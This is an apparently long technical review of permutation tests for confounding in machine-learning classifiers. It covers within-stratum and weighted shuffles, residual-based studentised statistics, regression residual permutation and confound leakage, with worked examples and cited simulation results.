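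A user reported this in Lightrun's copy of the GitHub issue *permutation_test_score shuffling when a group enforces a specific label*. In the report's example, ten samples are divided into eight groups, and samples in the same group always have the same label. Ten successive shuffles all left the labels unchanged. The same happened when every sample had its own group, which the user expected to be equivalent to having no groups. The user had assumed that the function would do whole-block shuffling, which moves labels between groups while keeping each group's samples together. In November 2021 a maintainer discussed supporting both behaviours, but was unsure whether to add a parameter or detect the case automatically. The documentation still describes only shuffling within groups.

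If the shuffle leaves the labels unchanged and the classifier is deterministic, every shuffled score equals the real one and p is exactly 1. The analyst may mistake this for evidence that the classifier found nothing. The failure is harder to notice with a random forest or a neural network that starts from different random numbers each time. The scores then differ slightly between runs, and the p-value looks ordinary but depends only on chance differences in training. An analyst who sees shuffled scores clustered tightly around the real score, far above the level of guessing, should check directly whether the labels moved, because a strong confounder produces a similar pattern.

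Since version 1.6, the function no longer accepts the groups argument if the user has switched on a setting called metadata routing. The user has to supply the labels through the params argument instead.

When a study has both a confounder and several recordings per person, one set of group labels can't handle both. The analyst could use the group labels for the confounder and give the function a ready-made list of splits that keeps each person's recordings together. The function would still shuffle recordings one by one within a stratum, though, and give one person's recordings conflicting diagnoses. It is safer to write the loop by hand and shuffle diagnoses by person within each stratum. The code should confirm that each shuffle keeps the number of ill people in every stratum the same and that most shuffles change at least some labels.

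## Continuous or numerous confounders: bins and weighted shuffles

Within-stratum shuffling is exact when everyone in a stratum has the same value of the confounder. Few people are precisely the same age or move their heads by the same amount in a scanner, so analysts usually divide a continuous confounder into bins and shuffle within each bin. People in the same bin still differ a little, and a classifier can use those differences to predict the outcome.

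### Confounding inside the bins

Suppose the confounder C is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, a person with value C is ill with probability C, and the only feature is C itself. The conditional null is true, because the feature adds no information about illness once you know C. The covariance between the feature and the outcome is the variance of C, which is 1/12.

Suppose we cut C into K bins of equal width and shuffle outcomes within each. Inside a bin, the variance of C is 1/(12K²), so the feature and the outcome still have a covariance of 1/(12K²). That is 1/K² of the original covariance, or 4% with five bins and 1% with ten.

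This sounds negligible, but the null distribution narrows too. Let the score be the sum of feature times outcome over n people. The real score exceeds the average shuffled score by about n/(12K²). The variance of the shuffled score is about n times the variance of the feature in a bin, 1/(12K²), times the variance of the outcome in a bin, which averages about 1/6. The expected z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the real score exceeds the average shuffled one, is therefore

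z = [n/(12K²)] / √[n/(72K²)] = √(n/2) / K ≈ 0.7√n / K

With 400 people, z is 2.8 for five bins and 1.4 for ten.

A feature that copies C exactly is an extreme case. If the feature is instead C plus an independent random number between 0 and 1, the noise keeps the null distribution wide, and z falls roughly with K² rather than K. The table gives approximate error rates for both features with 400 people, when the test rejects high scores at the 5% level.

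| Bins | Covariance left | Feature equals C: z | Type I error | Feature is C plus noise: z | Type I error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 2.8 | 87% | 0.55 | 14% |
| 10 | 1% | 1.4 | 40% | 0.14 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.7 | 17% | 0.03 | 5% |

As with free shuffling, more data make the problem worse. If an analyst keeps the same ten age groups as a study grows to 40,000 people, z is 14 for the exact copy and 1.4 for the noisy feature, whose false positive rate climbs from 7% to about 40%. The number of bins has to grow in proportion to √n for the exact copy, and to the fourth root of n for the noisy feature, to hold that rate steady.

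### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Finer bins help only if the feature and the outcome change gradually with the confounder, and nobody can check that from the data alone. More generally, Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that if a test keeps its type I error at or below 5% for every continuous distribution that satisfies the conditional null, its power is at most 5% against every continuous alternative. Such a test does no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

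A continuous confounder never takes the same value twice, so no two people in a sample are strictly comparable. The thousandth decimal digit of C could in principle determine both the feature and the outcome. The conditional null would then be true, but any sample would look as if the feature and outcome were related among people with the same C. A test that never gives a false positive on such data can't detect real relationships either.

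The theorem does not cover a confounder with a few discrete values, because those values repeat. For a continuous confounder, every method needs an added assumption. Bins require that the feature or the outcome vary smoothly with the confounder. Weighted shuffles require a model of how the feature or the outcome depends on the confounder. The residual-based statistics in the next section require good estimates of the average feature and average outcome at each value of the confounder.

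### Narrow bins and pairs of neighbours

In *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, Kim, Neykov and colleagues study a test that fixes the bins in advance and shuffles within them. Assuming smoothness, they recommend about n^(2/5) bins for n samples, which gives the best achievable power as n grows. That is about 11 bins for 400 people and 40 for 10,000.

Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) extended the method in a paper subtitled *An adaptive binning perspective*. The analyst may use everyone's confounder values to choose the bins, but not their features or outcomes. The simplest scheme sorts people by C and puts every m neighbours in a bin. The smallest bins have m = 2, so each person can swap outcomes with only one neighbour.

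Their bound on the type I error uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Each bin contributes the product of 4(m − 1), the largest distance between the feature distributions of any two members, and the largest distance between the outcome distributions of any two members. For any score, the type I error exceeds the stated level by at most the sum of these products over all bins.

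In the example with the noisy feature, both distances between two people equal the gap between their values of C. With 400 people in 200 neighbouring pairs, the gaps average 1/400 and their squares average about 2/400². The excess error rate is therefore at most 4 × 200 × 2/400² = 0.01, so a test at the 5% level has an error rate of at most 6%. With ten bins of 40 people, the same formula gives more than 15, which is useless as a bound on an error rate. The actual rate for the score in the table is only about 7%, but the bound has to hold for every score, including the one most sensitive to the confounding that remains within bins.

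The bound multiplies the two distances, so only one of them needs to be small. If everyone in a bin has the same chance of being ill, the excess is zero however differently their scans depend on age. Kim and colleagues' earlier bound grows with √n times the width of the bins, while the new one grows with the square of that quantity, which is much smaller when the bins are narrow. Chen and colleagues also proved a second bound for scores that add up over bins, as the accuracy of a fixed classifier does. This bound permits wider bins, because the error rate approaches the stated level if the number of bins grows faster than n^(2/5), whereas the first bound requires growth faster than √n.

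Narrow bins reduce power. In a model where the feature and the outcome share a normally distributed signal, bins of m people achieve √((m − 1)/m) of the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test, as long as the signal is weak. For pairs this is 0.71, so matching the best test's power takes about twice as many people. For bins of six it is 0.91, which takes about 20% more people. With a yes-or-no outcome, many pairs also contribute nothing to the test because both people have the same outcome.

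In Chen and colleagues' simulations of this model, a wavy curve linked the confounder to both variables, and sample sizes ranged from 200 to 6,400. Bins of six people gave nearly as much power as the best possible test, which uses the true distributions. Bins of √n people appeared to give even more power because their type I error was badly inflated. In small samples, tests with the largest bins rejected a true conditional null almost every time. Bins with equal numbers of people also gave more power than equal-width intervals with the same average number of people.

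A second simulation tested how far apart neighbours can be. The researchers paired neighbours but spread the confounder over a wider range as the sample size n grew. The error rate settled at 5% when the range grew no faster than n^0.6 and stayed too high when it grew as n^0.75. In a third simulation, the confounder was a position on a ring in the plane. Bins that followed the ring gave the test more power than a square grid did, and both kept the error rate close to its stated level.

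Pairing works less well when there are many confounders. Ten yes-or-no confounders make 1,024 combinations, more than the number of people in many studies, so most strata would be empty or hold one person. With ten continuous confounders, even nearest neighbours are poorly matched. If each confounder ranges from 0 to 1 independently, the nearest neighbour of a typical person in a sample of 400 is at least half a unit away, compared with about 1.3 units between two people picked at random.

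The product in the bound suggests another method for a yes-or-no outcome. The analyst can use a separate sample to estimate each person's chance of being ill from all ten confounders, then pair people by that estimate. Paired people may differ in age and sex, but if the estimates are right, they have the same chance of being ill, which is enough to make their outcomes exchangeable. This method replaces the smoothness assumption with the assumption that the risk model is correct.

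### Shuffles that move outcomes only a short distance

If an age bin ends at 65, a 65-year-old can swap outcomes with a 46-year-old in the same bin but not with a 66-year-old. It seems more natural to allow any shuffle that moves each outcome by no more than, say, five years. Similarly, geneticists sometimes shuffle traits only among people of similar ancestry, and ecologists only among nearby sites.

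These shuffles usually don't form a group. If people are aged 50, 55 and 60, one shuffle may move an outcome from 50 to 55 and another may move it from 55 to 60, but doing both moves it ten years, which the rule forbids. The proof that a permutation test is valid then fails, even if the outcomes are fully exchangeable.

In *Monte Carlo testing*, Barber and Ramdas (2026) constructed an extreme case. One person sits at a hub, and the others are at distance 1 from the hub but about 1.4 from each other. If outcomes can move a distance of at most 1, a permitted shuffle either changes nothing or swaps the hub's outcome with one other person's. The test statistic is the product of all the differences between pairs of outcomes, which changes sign whenever two outcomes swap. The real value is positive in half of all samples. In those samples, each of the n − 1 swaps makes it negative, so p is 1/n.

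People's positions are random in this example, and an arrangement with exactly one hub arises in about 37% of samples. The p-value is therefore 1/n in at least 18% of samples, even though the outcomes are unrelated to anything else. With 100 people, that is a p-value of 0.01, which a valid test would give, or go below, in at most 1% of samples. Barber and Ramdas chose the statistic to make the failure as bad as possible. An ordinary accuracy score would probably do less damage, but the p-value would still not be guaranteed to be valid.

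Their fix is to apply two random shuffles in a row, each moving outcomes at most half the permitted distance, so that no outcome moves further than before. The chance that p is at most α is then at most 2α, for any statistic chosen in advance and any number of shuffles. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, an analyst should reject only when p is 0.025 or less. The proof works because the real data and each shuffled copy are all one short shuffle away from the same midpoint, so the real data have no special position relative to it.

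By the same argument, the balanced permutations used in genomics have an error rate of at most about twice the stated level, plus a term that Barber and Ramdas expect to be of order 1/n. Very small p-values from these permutations therefore mean little.

Barber and Ramdas's proof that the two-step shuffle is valid assumes that outcomes are unrelated to position as well as to the features. If position is a confounder, people a short distance apart still have slightly different chances of being ill, and the two-step shuffle doesn't correct for that. Fixed bins have the same residual confounding, but the shuffles within them form a group, so they don't need the repair.

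### Weighting shuffles by plausibility

The conditional permutation test of Berrett and colleagues needs no bins. Every arrangement is allowed, but implausible ones rarely come up. The analyst needs a model q(x | c) of how likely each feature value x is for a person with confounder value c. The test rearranges the feature values and draws each arrangement π with probability

P(π) = q(x_π(1) | c₁) × … × q(x_π(n) | cₙ) / (the sum of this product over all arrangements)

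Suppose a yes-or-no feature x matches the confounder c with probability 0.9, and that one person has c = 1 and x = 1 while another has c = 0 and x = 0. The observed arrangement has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the arrangement with the x values swapped has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The test therefore swaps the two values with probability 0.01/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2%. Free shuffling would swap them half the time, producing many datasets in which the feature and the confounder disagree.

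With a continuous confounder such as age, the swap probability changes gradually. Suppose a brain measurement rises by 0.1 a year on average, with normally distributed scatter of standard deviation 1. The odds of swapping two people's measurements are then exp(−0.1 × difference in measurement × difference in age). If the older person's measurement is 2 units higher, the test swaps them with probability 1.8% when they are 20 years apart, 40% when they are two years apart, and 50% when they are the same age. Shuffling within bins instead treats every pair as either fully interchangeable or not interchangeable at all.

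The test is exact if the model is right, no matter how the outcome depends on the confounders. Under the conditional null, the outcomes carry no information about which person has which feature value once the confounders are known, so the real arrangement is itself a random draw from the weighted distribution.

Even 50 people have too many possible arrangements to list, so Berrett and colleagues draw them step by step. The computer divides the sample into random pairs, swaps each pair with the probability above, and repeats this for 50 rounds. It stores the result as a hub, then runs another 50 rounds from the hub for each shuffled copy. Because the real data and all the copies are the same number of rounds from the hub, they stay exchangeable even if 50 rounds are too few to mix the values thoroughly, and the only harm is lower power.

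Barber and Ramdas point out that when mixing is poor, the p-value depends heavily on which hub the computer draws, so two analysts with the same data can get quite different p-values. Starting every copy from the real data removes this variation but can inflate the type I error. With an even number of rounds, the error rate is still at most twice the stated level. With an odd number it can be much worse, so anyone who uses this method should choose an even number.

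### Choosing which variable to model

The conditional null is symmetric in the features and the outcome, so an analyst can keep the features in place and rearrange the outcomes, using a model of the outcome given the confounder. This is usually easier when testing a classifier, because a yes-or-no diagnosis is simpler to model than ten thousand scan features. In the 400-person data, people with C have an 80% chance of being ill and the others have a 20% chance. An ill person with C and a healthy person without C would swap outcomes with probability 0.04/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 6%.

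Berrett and colleagues show that multiplying q by any factor that depends only on the value being shuffled leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can be wrong by such a factor. For example, an analyst can estimate the risk of illness by age in the general population and apply it to a study that recruited equal numbers of patients and controls. This recruitment multiplies everyone's odds of illness by the same factor, which cancels out of every swap.

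Berrett and colleagues applied the test to a bicycle-sharing scheme in Washington, D.C., to check whether members and casual users take different amounts of time to make the same journey. The confounders were the route and the time of day, which have far too many values to bin usefully. They modelled journey times using 149,912 rides from September and November 2011, then tested 7,346 rides from October. User type was related to journey time (p = 0.001, the smallest possible value with 1,000 copies). The date and the day of the week were not clearly related to it (p = 0.11 and 0.20).

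### When the model is wrong

If the model is only approximate, the type I error exceeds the stated level by at most the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions of the whole list of feature values. Small errors for each person add up over the list, so testing more people requires a better model. If a model with k parameters is fitted to N separate people and used to test n people, the distance is of order √(nk/N). To test 50 people with about 20 confounders, N should therefore be well above 1,000.

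Simulations suggest that this is pessimistic for ordinary scores. With 50 test cases, 20 confounders and plain correlation as the statistic, the error rate was close to 5% once N exceeded 50. The theorem allows for the statistic most sensitive to errors in the model, and correlation is much less sensitive.

Using the wrong kind of model does more harm. When the feature depended on the confounders along a curve but the model assumed a straight line, the permutation test's error rate rose with the curvature. It rose less than that of the related conditional randomization test, which draws new feature values from the model instead of rearranging the real ones, but the permutation test had slightly less power.

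Many studies have no separate sample for fitting the model. Fitting it to the same data the test uses made the test somewhat conservative in small simulated samples, but Berrett and colleagues have no proof that covers this case.

### Testing a classifier's predictions

*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) applies weighted shuffles to a trained classifier in two tests with different null hypotheses. Both tests use only each person's prediction, outcome and confounder value, so they don't require retraining the classifier.

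The full confounder test applies the conditional null hypothesis to the classifier's predictions. Rejecting it is evidence that the classifier has learned something beyond the confounder.

The partial confounder test is a weighted version of the earlier check that shuffles the confounder among people with the same outcome. The weights come from a model of the confounder given the outcome. The null hypothesis is that predictions and the confounder are unrelated among people with the same outcome, so rejecting it is evidence that the classifier relies on the confounder. A low p-value therefore counts against the classifier, whereas in the full test it counts in the classifier's favor. Three classifiers from the 400-person data show how the two tests combine.

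| Classifier | Full test's null | Partial test's null |
|---|---|---|
| Follows C only | True | False |
| Follows C, with real signal added | False | False |
| Detects the disease only | False | True |

Spisak models a numerical confounder with a smooth curve and normally distributed scatter, and a categorical one with logistic regression. In simulations, the partial test kept its error rate near 5% unless the distributions were extremely skewed and heavy-tailed. Partial Spearman correlation, a common alternative based on ranks, failed even when the data departed only slightly from normality or a straight line. With 1,000 people, the partial test had at least a 94% chance of detecting a confounder that accounted for about 4% of the variance in the predictions. Like Chaibub Neto's, Spisak's formula for p leaves out the 1s.

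Spisak then tested models trained on patterns of brain connectivity. For 999 people from the Human Connectome Project, the models predicted scores on a reasoning test. For 866 people from a collection of autism studies, they predicted the diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.71. Spisak also trained versions of each model on corrected features. One correction subtracts the part of each feature that the confounder predicts. The other, ComBat, is a standard method for removing differences between batches of data. R² is the share of variance in one variable that another accounts for.

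| Target | Confounder | R² with target | R² with predictions, uncorrected | Partial test p: uncorrected | After subtraction | After ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | Acquisition batch | 0.032 | 0.071 | < 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Reasoning score | Age group | 0.011 | 0.034 | < 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Autism | Imaging centre | 0.019 | 0.169 | < 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.009 |
| Autism | Head movement | 0.028 | 0.111 | < 0.0001 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

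All four uncorrected results show confounding. The imaging centre accounted for only 2% of the variance in diagnosis but 17% of the variance in the autism model's predictions. An analyst who trusted ComBat would have missed the confounding it left behind. Both corrections for centre raised the autism model's AUC to 0.75.

The p-values of 1.0 mean that practically every shuffled copy of the confounder matched the predictions at least as well as the real one did. Under the partial null, predictions should keep some association with the confounder, because both are related to the outcome. Subtraction appears to have removed that association too. The test detects only associations that are too strong, so it can't detect a correction that removes too much.

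Raimondo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, used both tests on a much larger scale. They trained models on 4,677 brain measurements from 28,088 people in the UK Biobank, a British health study, to predict seven sleep traits, including insomnia, snoring and daytime napping. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, ranged from 0.50, the level expected from guessing, to 0.59.

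The partial test found that age and sex influenced the best models for every trait except chronotype (whether someone is a morning or an evening person). The full test rejected its null for all seven traits (p ≤ 0.001), so none of the models appeared to rely on age and sex alone. On its own, the full test's result could be mistaken for evidence that brain scans reveal how people sleep.

The researchers also trained models on age and sex alone. These did about as well as the brain models for most traits, better for napping and ease of getting up in the morning, and worse only for sleep duration. With a sample of this size, the full test can give a significant result because the brain measurements contribute very slightly, or because the model of how sleep depends on age and sex is slightly wrong. The p-value can't distinguish between these explanations.

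## Keeping free shuffling but changing the statistic

An analyst can keep free shuffling and replace accuracy with another score. In the 400-person data, a classifier that only follows C has an accuracy of 74%, compared with a freely shuffled baseline of 50%. A score that averages zero for this classifier both before and after the shuffle would avoid this problem. Statisticians build such scores from residuals, the differences between observed values and the values a model predicts from the confounder alone.

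### Multiplying residuals

Let X be the classifier's answer and Y the outcome, each coded 1 or 0. For each person, the analyst subtracts the average X among people with the same value of C from that person's X, does the same for Y, and multiplies the two residuals. The statistic is the average of these products.

Among the 200 people with C, 90% get a positive answer and 80% are ill. So a positive answer has a residual of 0.1 and a negative answer has a residual of −0.9, while being ill has a residual of 0.2 and being healthy has a residual of −0.8.

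| People with C | Number | Answer residual | Outcome residual | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive answer, ill | 144 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2.88 |
| Positive answer, healthy | 36 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.08 | −2.88 |
| Negative answer, ill | 16 | −0.9 | 0.2 | −0.18 | −2.88 |
| Negative answer, healthy | 4 | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0.72 | 2.88 |

The totals add up to zero. The people without C are a mirror image, so their totals also add up to zero, and the average product is 0. In the version with real signal, the products add up to 8 in each group, so the average is 16/400 = 0.04. The subtraction has removed the between-group part of the covariance, which inflated the accuracy, so the average product is the within-group part.

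With a confounder like age, the analyst needs regression models to estimate the average X and the average Y at each age, and these estimates will be somewhat wrong. Under the conditional null, the expected product of a person's two residuals equals the error in the X estimate times the error in the Y estimate. This is zero if either model is right and very small if both are slightly wrong. For example, if both estimates are off by 0.03 in the same direction, the bias is 0.0009. Adjusting only X would multiply its error by the average Y, which isn't small. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* proposed this statistic, the generalised covariance measure.

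### Correcting the spread

A free shuffle changes the statistic's variance, so centring it on zero isn't enough. In the first dataset, the answer residuals have a variance of 0.09 and the outcome residuals 0.16, so the average of 400 products has a standard deviation of √(0.09 × 0.16/400) = 0.006. After a free shuffle, the answers are independent of C, so the best prediction from C is about 0.5 for everyone. This raises the variance of the answer residuals to 0.25 and the standard deviation of the average to 0.010. With this wider baseline, a test at the 5% level rejects a true conditional null only about 0.3% of the time and misses real signals.

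The baseline can also be too narrow. Suppose that among the oldest 10% of people, half are ill and half get a positive answer, while among everyone else 2% are ill and 2% get a positive answer. Most of the variation in the products comes from the oldest people, but free shuffling spreads their positive answers over the whole sample. By the same calculation, the true standard deviation is 1.56 times the one from shuffling, so a test at the 5% level rejects a true conditional null about 15% of the time.

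Studentisation fixes both problems. The analyst divides the average product by an estimate of its own standard deviation:

T = √n × (average of the products) / (standard deviation of the products)

and recomputes the denominator after every shuffle. In large samples, T then has a standard deviation of about 1 in the real data under the conditional null and also in the shuffled data. Chung and Romano used the same device for comparing the means of groups with unequal variances. *Semi‐parametric analysis of overdispersed count and metric data with varying follow‐up times* explains the principle: the permutation distribution has to match the statistic's null distribution in large samples, and the studentised statistic is close to a standard normal distribution in both.

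| Classifier | Accuracy | Average product | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows C only | 74% | 0 | 0 |
| Follows C, with real signal added | 82% | 0.040 | 4.5 |
| Masked signal | 50% | 0.060 | 9.6 |
| Detects the disease only | 90% | 0.128 | 11.3 |
| Answer is C itself | 80% | 0 | undefined (0/0) |

Freely shuffled values of T scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, so the test gives the right answer for the first four classifiers. In the last row every answer residual is zero, so the classifier adds nothing to C. Studentising accuracy would not have worked, because it changes the spread of the baseline but leaves its centre at 50%.

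### Ai and Niu's test

Ai and Niu turned this idea into a general test. The version for residual products works as follows.

1. Fit one model that predicts X from the confounders and another that predicts Y from them. Compute both sets of residuals, their products and T.
2. Shuffle X across the whole sample, leaving Y and the confounders in place.
3. Refit the model for X to the shuffled values and compute new X residuals. Keep the Y residuals from step 1.
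4. Multiply the residuals and compute T with its own standard deviation.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and compute the p-value with the usual 1s.

The test can shuffle either X or Y. Ai and Niu recommend deciding in advance to shuffle whichever is more plausibly independent of the confounders, because the stronger of the test's two guarantees depends on that choice.

If the shuffled variable is independent of the other variable and the confounders taken together, the type I error is at most the stated level at any sample size. This holds even if the regression models fit poorly, because every ordering is equally likely and the test treats each one the same way. To keep that treatment the same, the model for X has to be refitted after each shuffle.

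Under the broader conditional null, the guarantee holds only in large samples and under certain conditions. Both models must become accurate as the sample grows, and the sample size times the product of their mean squared errors must shrink to zero. Both conditions hold, for example, if each model's typical error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). On shuffled data, where there is nothing to learn, the refitted model must also predict close to the overall average for everyone. Ai and Niu prove that this last condition holds for ordinary least squares, ridge and kernel ridge regression, and the lasso, but not for random forests, which they use in several of their simulations. The impossibility theorem for continuous confounders makes some such conditions unavoidable.

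An earlier paper, *The permuted score test for robust differential expression analysis* (2025), described these guarantees as two separate chances to control the type I error. It proved them for one model of gene counts and conjectured that they hold more widely. Its test divided by a standard deviation computed from that model, while Ai and Niu estimate the standard deviation from the products. In their simulations with count data, the model-based test rejected too often when the variance depended on the confounder in a way the model didn't allow for, while their own test stayed close to the stated level.

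Refitting a random forest hundreds of times is slow. For methods such as ridge regression, where the predictions are a fixed linear function of the data, each refit takes only one matrix multiplication. For other methods, the analyst can stop shuffling once the answer is clear. Ai and Niu stop without rejecting when 15 shuffled statistics have been at least as extreme as the real one, if the p-value is still above the significance level. If no shuffled statistic is that extreme, a test at the 5% level can reject after 285 shuffles.

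### Error rates in simulations and gene data

Since T is close to normal in large samples, an analyst could look up the p-value in a normal table instead of shuffling. Shuffling is useful when the sample is effectively small, as it is with rare mutations. Ai and Niu used real data on 466 mutations in 474 cancer cell lines and simulated a drug response that depended on some of the mutations. They then tested other mutations that had no effect of their own. The table shows how often each test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

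| Test | Rare mutations | Common mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Residual products, free shuffling | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Residual products, normal table | 1.3% | 4.9% |

An ordinary correlation test, which ignores the other mutations, rejected a true null hypothesis 24.6% of the time across both groups. Because the normal table was conservative for rare mutations, it also had less power. For a mutation carried by only four cell lines, it detected the largest simulated effect 42% of the time, compared with 72% for shuffling.

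Other methods did worse in some simulations. In three settings where the conditional null was true, a version of the conditional randomisation test from the previous section rejected it 10.8% to 12.5% of the time. Two tests that randomly flip the signs of the products had error rates of about 12% when only 2.5% of cases carried the perturbation, even with no confounding.

The last comparison used real data from a CRISPR screen, an experiment that disrupts genes in single cells and measures gene activity. Ai and Niu tested 50 pairs of a perturbation and a gene where they expected an effect because the perturbation targeted that gene, and 950 pairs where they expected none because the perturbation targeted nothing. They adjusted for batch and sequencing depth and repeated the analysis 20 times with new pairs of the second kind. The target was a false discovery rate of 5%, meaning that on average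 5% of the reported effects would be false.

| Method | False discovery rate | Real effects found |
|---|---|---|
| Standard parametric test | 6.56% | 78.0% |
| Free shuffling, model-based studentisation | 4.97% | 74.2% |
| Free shuffling, studentisation from the data | 4.56% | 72.2% |
| Sign flipping (two versions) | 58.9% | 75.1% |

The newer method did slightly worse here than its predecessor, which met the target and found more real effects. The newer method's advantage is that it protects against a wrong variance model, but that protection was apparently unnecessary for this dataset.

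Residual products can also miss dependence. If X and Y are positively related in one part of the sample and negatively in another, the products can cancel and average to zero even though the conditional null is false. Ai and Niu therefore give a version for another statistic, the projected covariance measure. It uses half the sample to learn a function of X and the confounders that predicts Y better than the confounders alone, then uses residual products to test that function on the other half. In simulations, this version had more power when Y depended on the square of X, while plain residual products did better when the relationship was linear.

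### Applying the test to a trained classifier

Ai and Niu don't discuss testing classifiers, so the following is an inference from their results. A classifier trained on other people reduces all of a person's features, even thousands of them, to one number, such as an estimated probability of illness. That number can take the place of X. The projected covariance measure supports this reading, because it also learns a function on one set of cases, holds it fixed, and shuffles only in the other set.

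The analyst would then need only the prediction, outcome and confounders for each test case, and wouldn't have to retrain the classifier. The confounders can be continuous and fairly numerous. Predicted probabilities are better than yes-or-no predictions because they retain more information.

The theory assumes independent cases drawn from one population. Repeated recordings of the same person and matching both break that assumption. As with any test of a fixed classifier, the result applies only to that classifier, not to the training procedure.

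### Permuting residuals in regression

Statisticians had been shuffling residuals in regression for decades before this. The best-known method is Freedman and Lane's, from 1983. Winkler and colleagues set it out for brain imaging, where the usual question is whether a variable X is related to a measurement Y after adjustment for confounders:

1. Regress Y on X and the confounders, and record the t-statistic for X.
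2. Regress Y on the confounders alone, and keep the predictions and the residuals.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add them back to the predictions. This makes a new Y that is still related to the confounders in the same way.
4. Regress the new Y on X and the confounders, and record the t-statistic.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and compare the real t-statistic with the shuffled ones.

If the analyst knew the true effects of the confounders, step 2 would recover the errors, and the test would be exact as long as those errors were exchangeable. But estimated residuals are not exchangeable even when the errors are. Suppose the confounder is the hospital, and the regression subtracts each hospital's average. If a hospital contributed only one patient, that patient's residual is always zero. With two patients, the residuals are equal and opposite and have half the variance of the errors, while with 100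 patients they have 99% of it. Shuffling moves residuals between hospitals as if these differences did not exist.

The discrepancy shrinks as the sample grows relative to the number of confounders. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) proves that permuting residuals is valid in large samples when the true errors are exchangeable. Winkler and colleagues checked small samples by simulating 1,536 scenarios with 12 to 96 observations, correlated and uncorrelated confounders, and four error distributions. In the half with no effect, they checked whether each method's error rate at the 5% level fell within the range expected from chance, roughly 3.8% to 6.5%. A method with a true error rate of exactly 5% would fall within that range in about 95% of scenarios.

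| Method | What it does | Within range | Above range | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman–Lane | Shuffles the residuals of Y | 88.7% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Smith | Shuffles the residuals of X | 89.3% | 2.9% | 72.9% |
| Manly | Shuffles Y itself, freely | 73.3% | 10.8% | 73.4% |
| Still–White | Shuffles the residuals of Y, then leaves the confounders out of the regression | 67.8% | 17.6% | 71.8% |
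| Ordinary t-test | No shuffling | 77.5% | 7.7% | 72.7% |

Manly's method is free shuffling with an adjusted statistic, much like Ai and Niu's. Its error rates were erratic mainly in scenarios that also flipped the signs of skewed data, which violates its assumptions. Many people use the Still–White method without knowing its name when they adjust the data for age and sex, save the residuals, and run a standard permutation test on them. When X was correlated with the confounder, the test was often far too conservative, and in one scenario with 48 observations its error rate was 0.3%.

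Exact versions exist for small samples. *Residual Permutation Test for High-Dimensional Regression Coefficient Testing* (Wen, Wang and Wang, 2022) presents a test that removes both the covariates and a shuffled copy of them from Y. It is exact whenever the errors are exchangeable and there are fewer than half as many covariates as observations. An earlier exact test needed about 19 observations per covariate to work at the 5% level. The paper also reports how far inexact tests can exceed their level. With 300 observations, 100 covariates and extremely heavy-tailed data, a simple residual permutation test at the 1% level had a false positive rate of 1.58%, and the classical F-test had a rate of 2.43%.

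Making a test exact reduces its power. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model*, study a related test whose error rate can reach twice the stated level in the worst case, and they prove that this factor can't be improved without further assumptions. In their simulations, though, the test was very conservative. With 300 observations and 100 covariates, it rejected less than 1% of the time at the 5% level.

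All these regression methods assume that the confounders have linear effects and that the errors are exchangeable. A yes-or-no diagnosis violates the second assumption. In the 400-person data, a healthy person with C has a residual of −0.8, and nobody without C can have that value. Freedman and Lane's method might move a residual of 0.8 from an ill person without C to someone with C, whose new "outcome" would be 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The regression will still run, and the results may be adequate in large samples if the error variance is similar across groups, but the test isn't exact. For diagnoses, the studentised residual-product test is safer.

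### Removing the confounder from the features first

The methods so far compute residuals after the classifier has made its predictions. More commonly, researchers regress each feature on the confounders first and train the classifier on the residuals. With a flexible classifier, this can add information about the confounders to the features instead of removing it, as Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) documented in *Confound-leakage*.

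The 400-person data show how this happens. Suppose a second classifier uses the first classifier's answer as a feature. Before adjustment, the feature is 1 or 0 and matches C for 90% of people. After adjustment, people with C have the values 0.1 and −0.9, and people without C have 0.9 and −0.1. Each value belongs to only one group, so the adjusted feature identifies C perfectly. A decision tree, which splits the data at thresholds, can learn which values belong to people with C, label all those people as ill, and be right 80% of the time. A linear model can't, because the adjusted feature has zero correlation with C.

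If the analyst then shuffles the outcomes freely, the baseline is 50% and the test rejects. The adjustment has made the confounding worse, even though it looks like a reason to trust the result. Residual products avoid this problem because no model is trained on the residuals. The analyst only multiplies and averages them, and that average is zero under the conditional null.

Hamdan and colleagues tested the usual procedure, fitting the adjustment on the training data only, on ten public datasets. They used the outcome itself as the confounder, since that is the strongest one possible. Proper removal should have left the features with almost no information about the outcome. Instead, performance rose in 8 of the 10 datasets for decision trees, 7 for random forests, 7 for small neural networks and 5 for support vector machines with a nonlinear kernel. It fell for linear models, as it should.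 In a bank's marketing data, the AUC of a tree with only two levels rose from 0.75 to 0.98, although the typical feature still correlated at 0.99 with its original version.

Using the outcome itself as the confounder is unrealistic, so they also simulated confounders whose correlation with the outcome ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. Performance rose in 5 of the 10 datasets at one or more of these strengths. They found two causes of leakage. Features with few distinct values, such as counts and ages in whole years, leak in the way shown above. Skewed or otherwise non-normal features leak because subtracting each group's average leaves the groups with differently shaped distributions. Leakage increases with the number of features.

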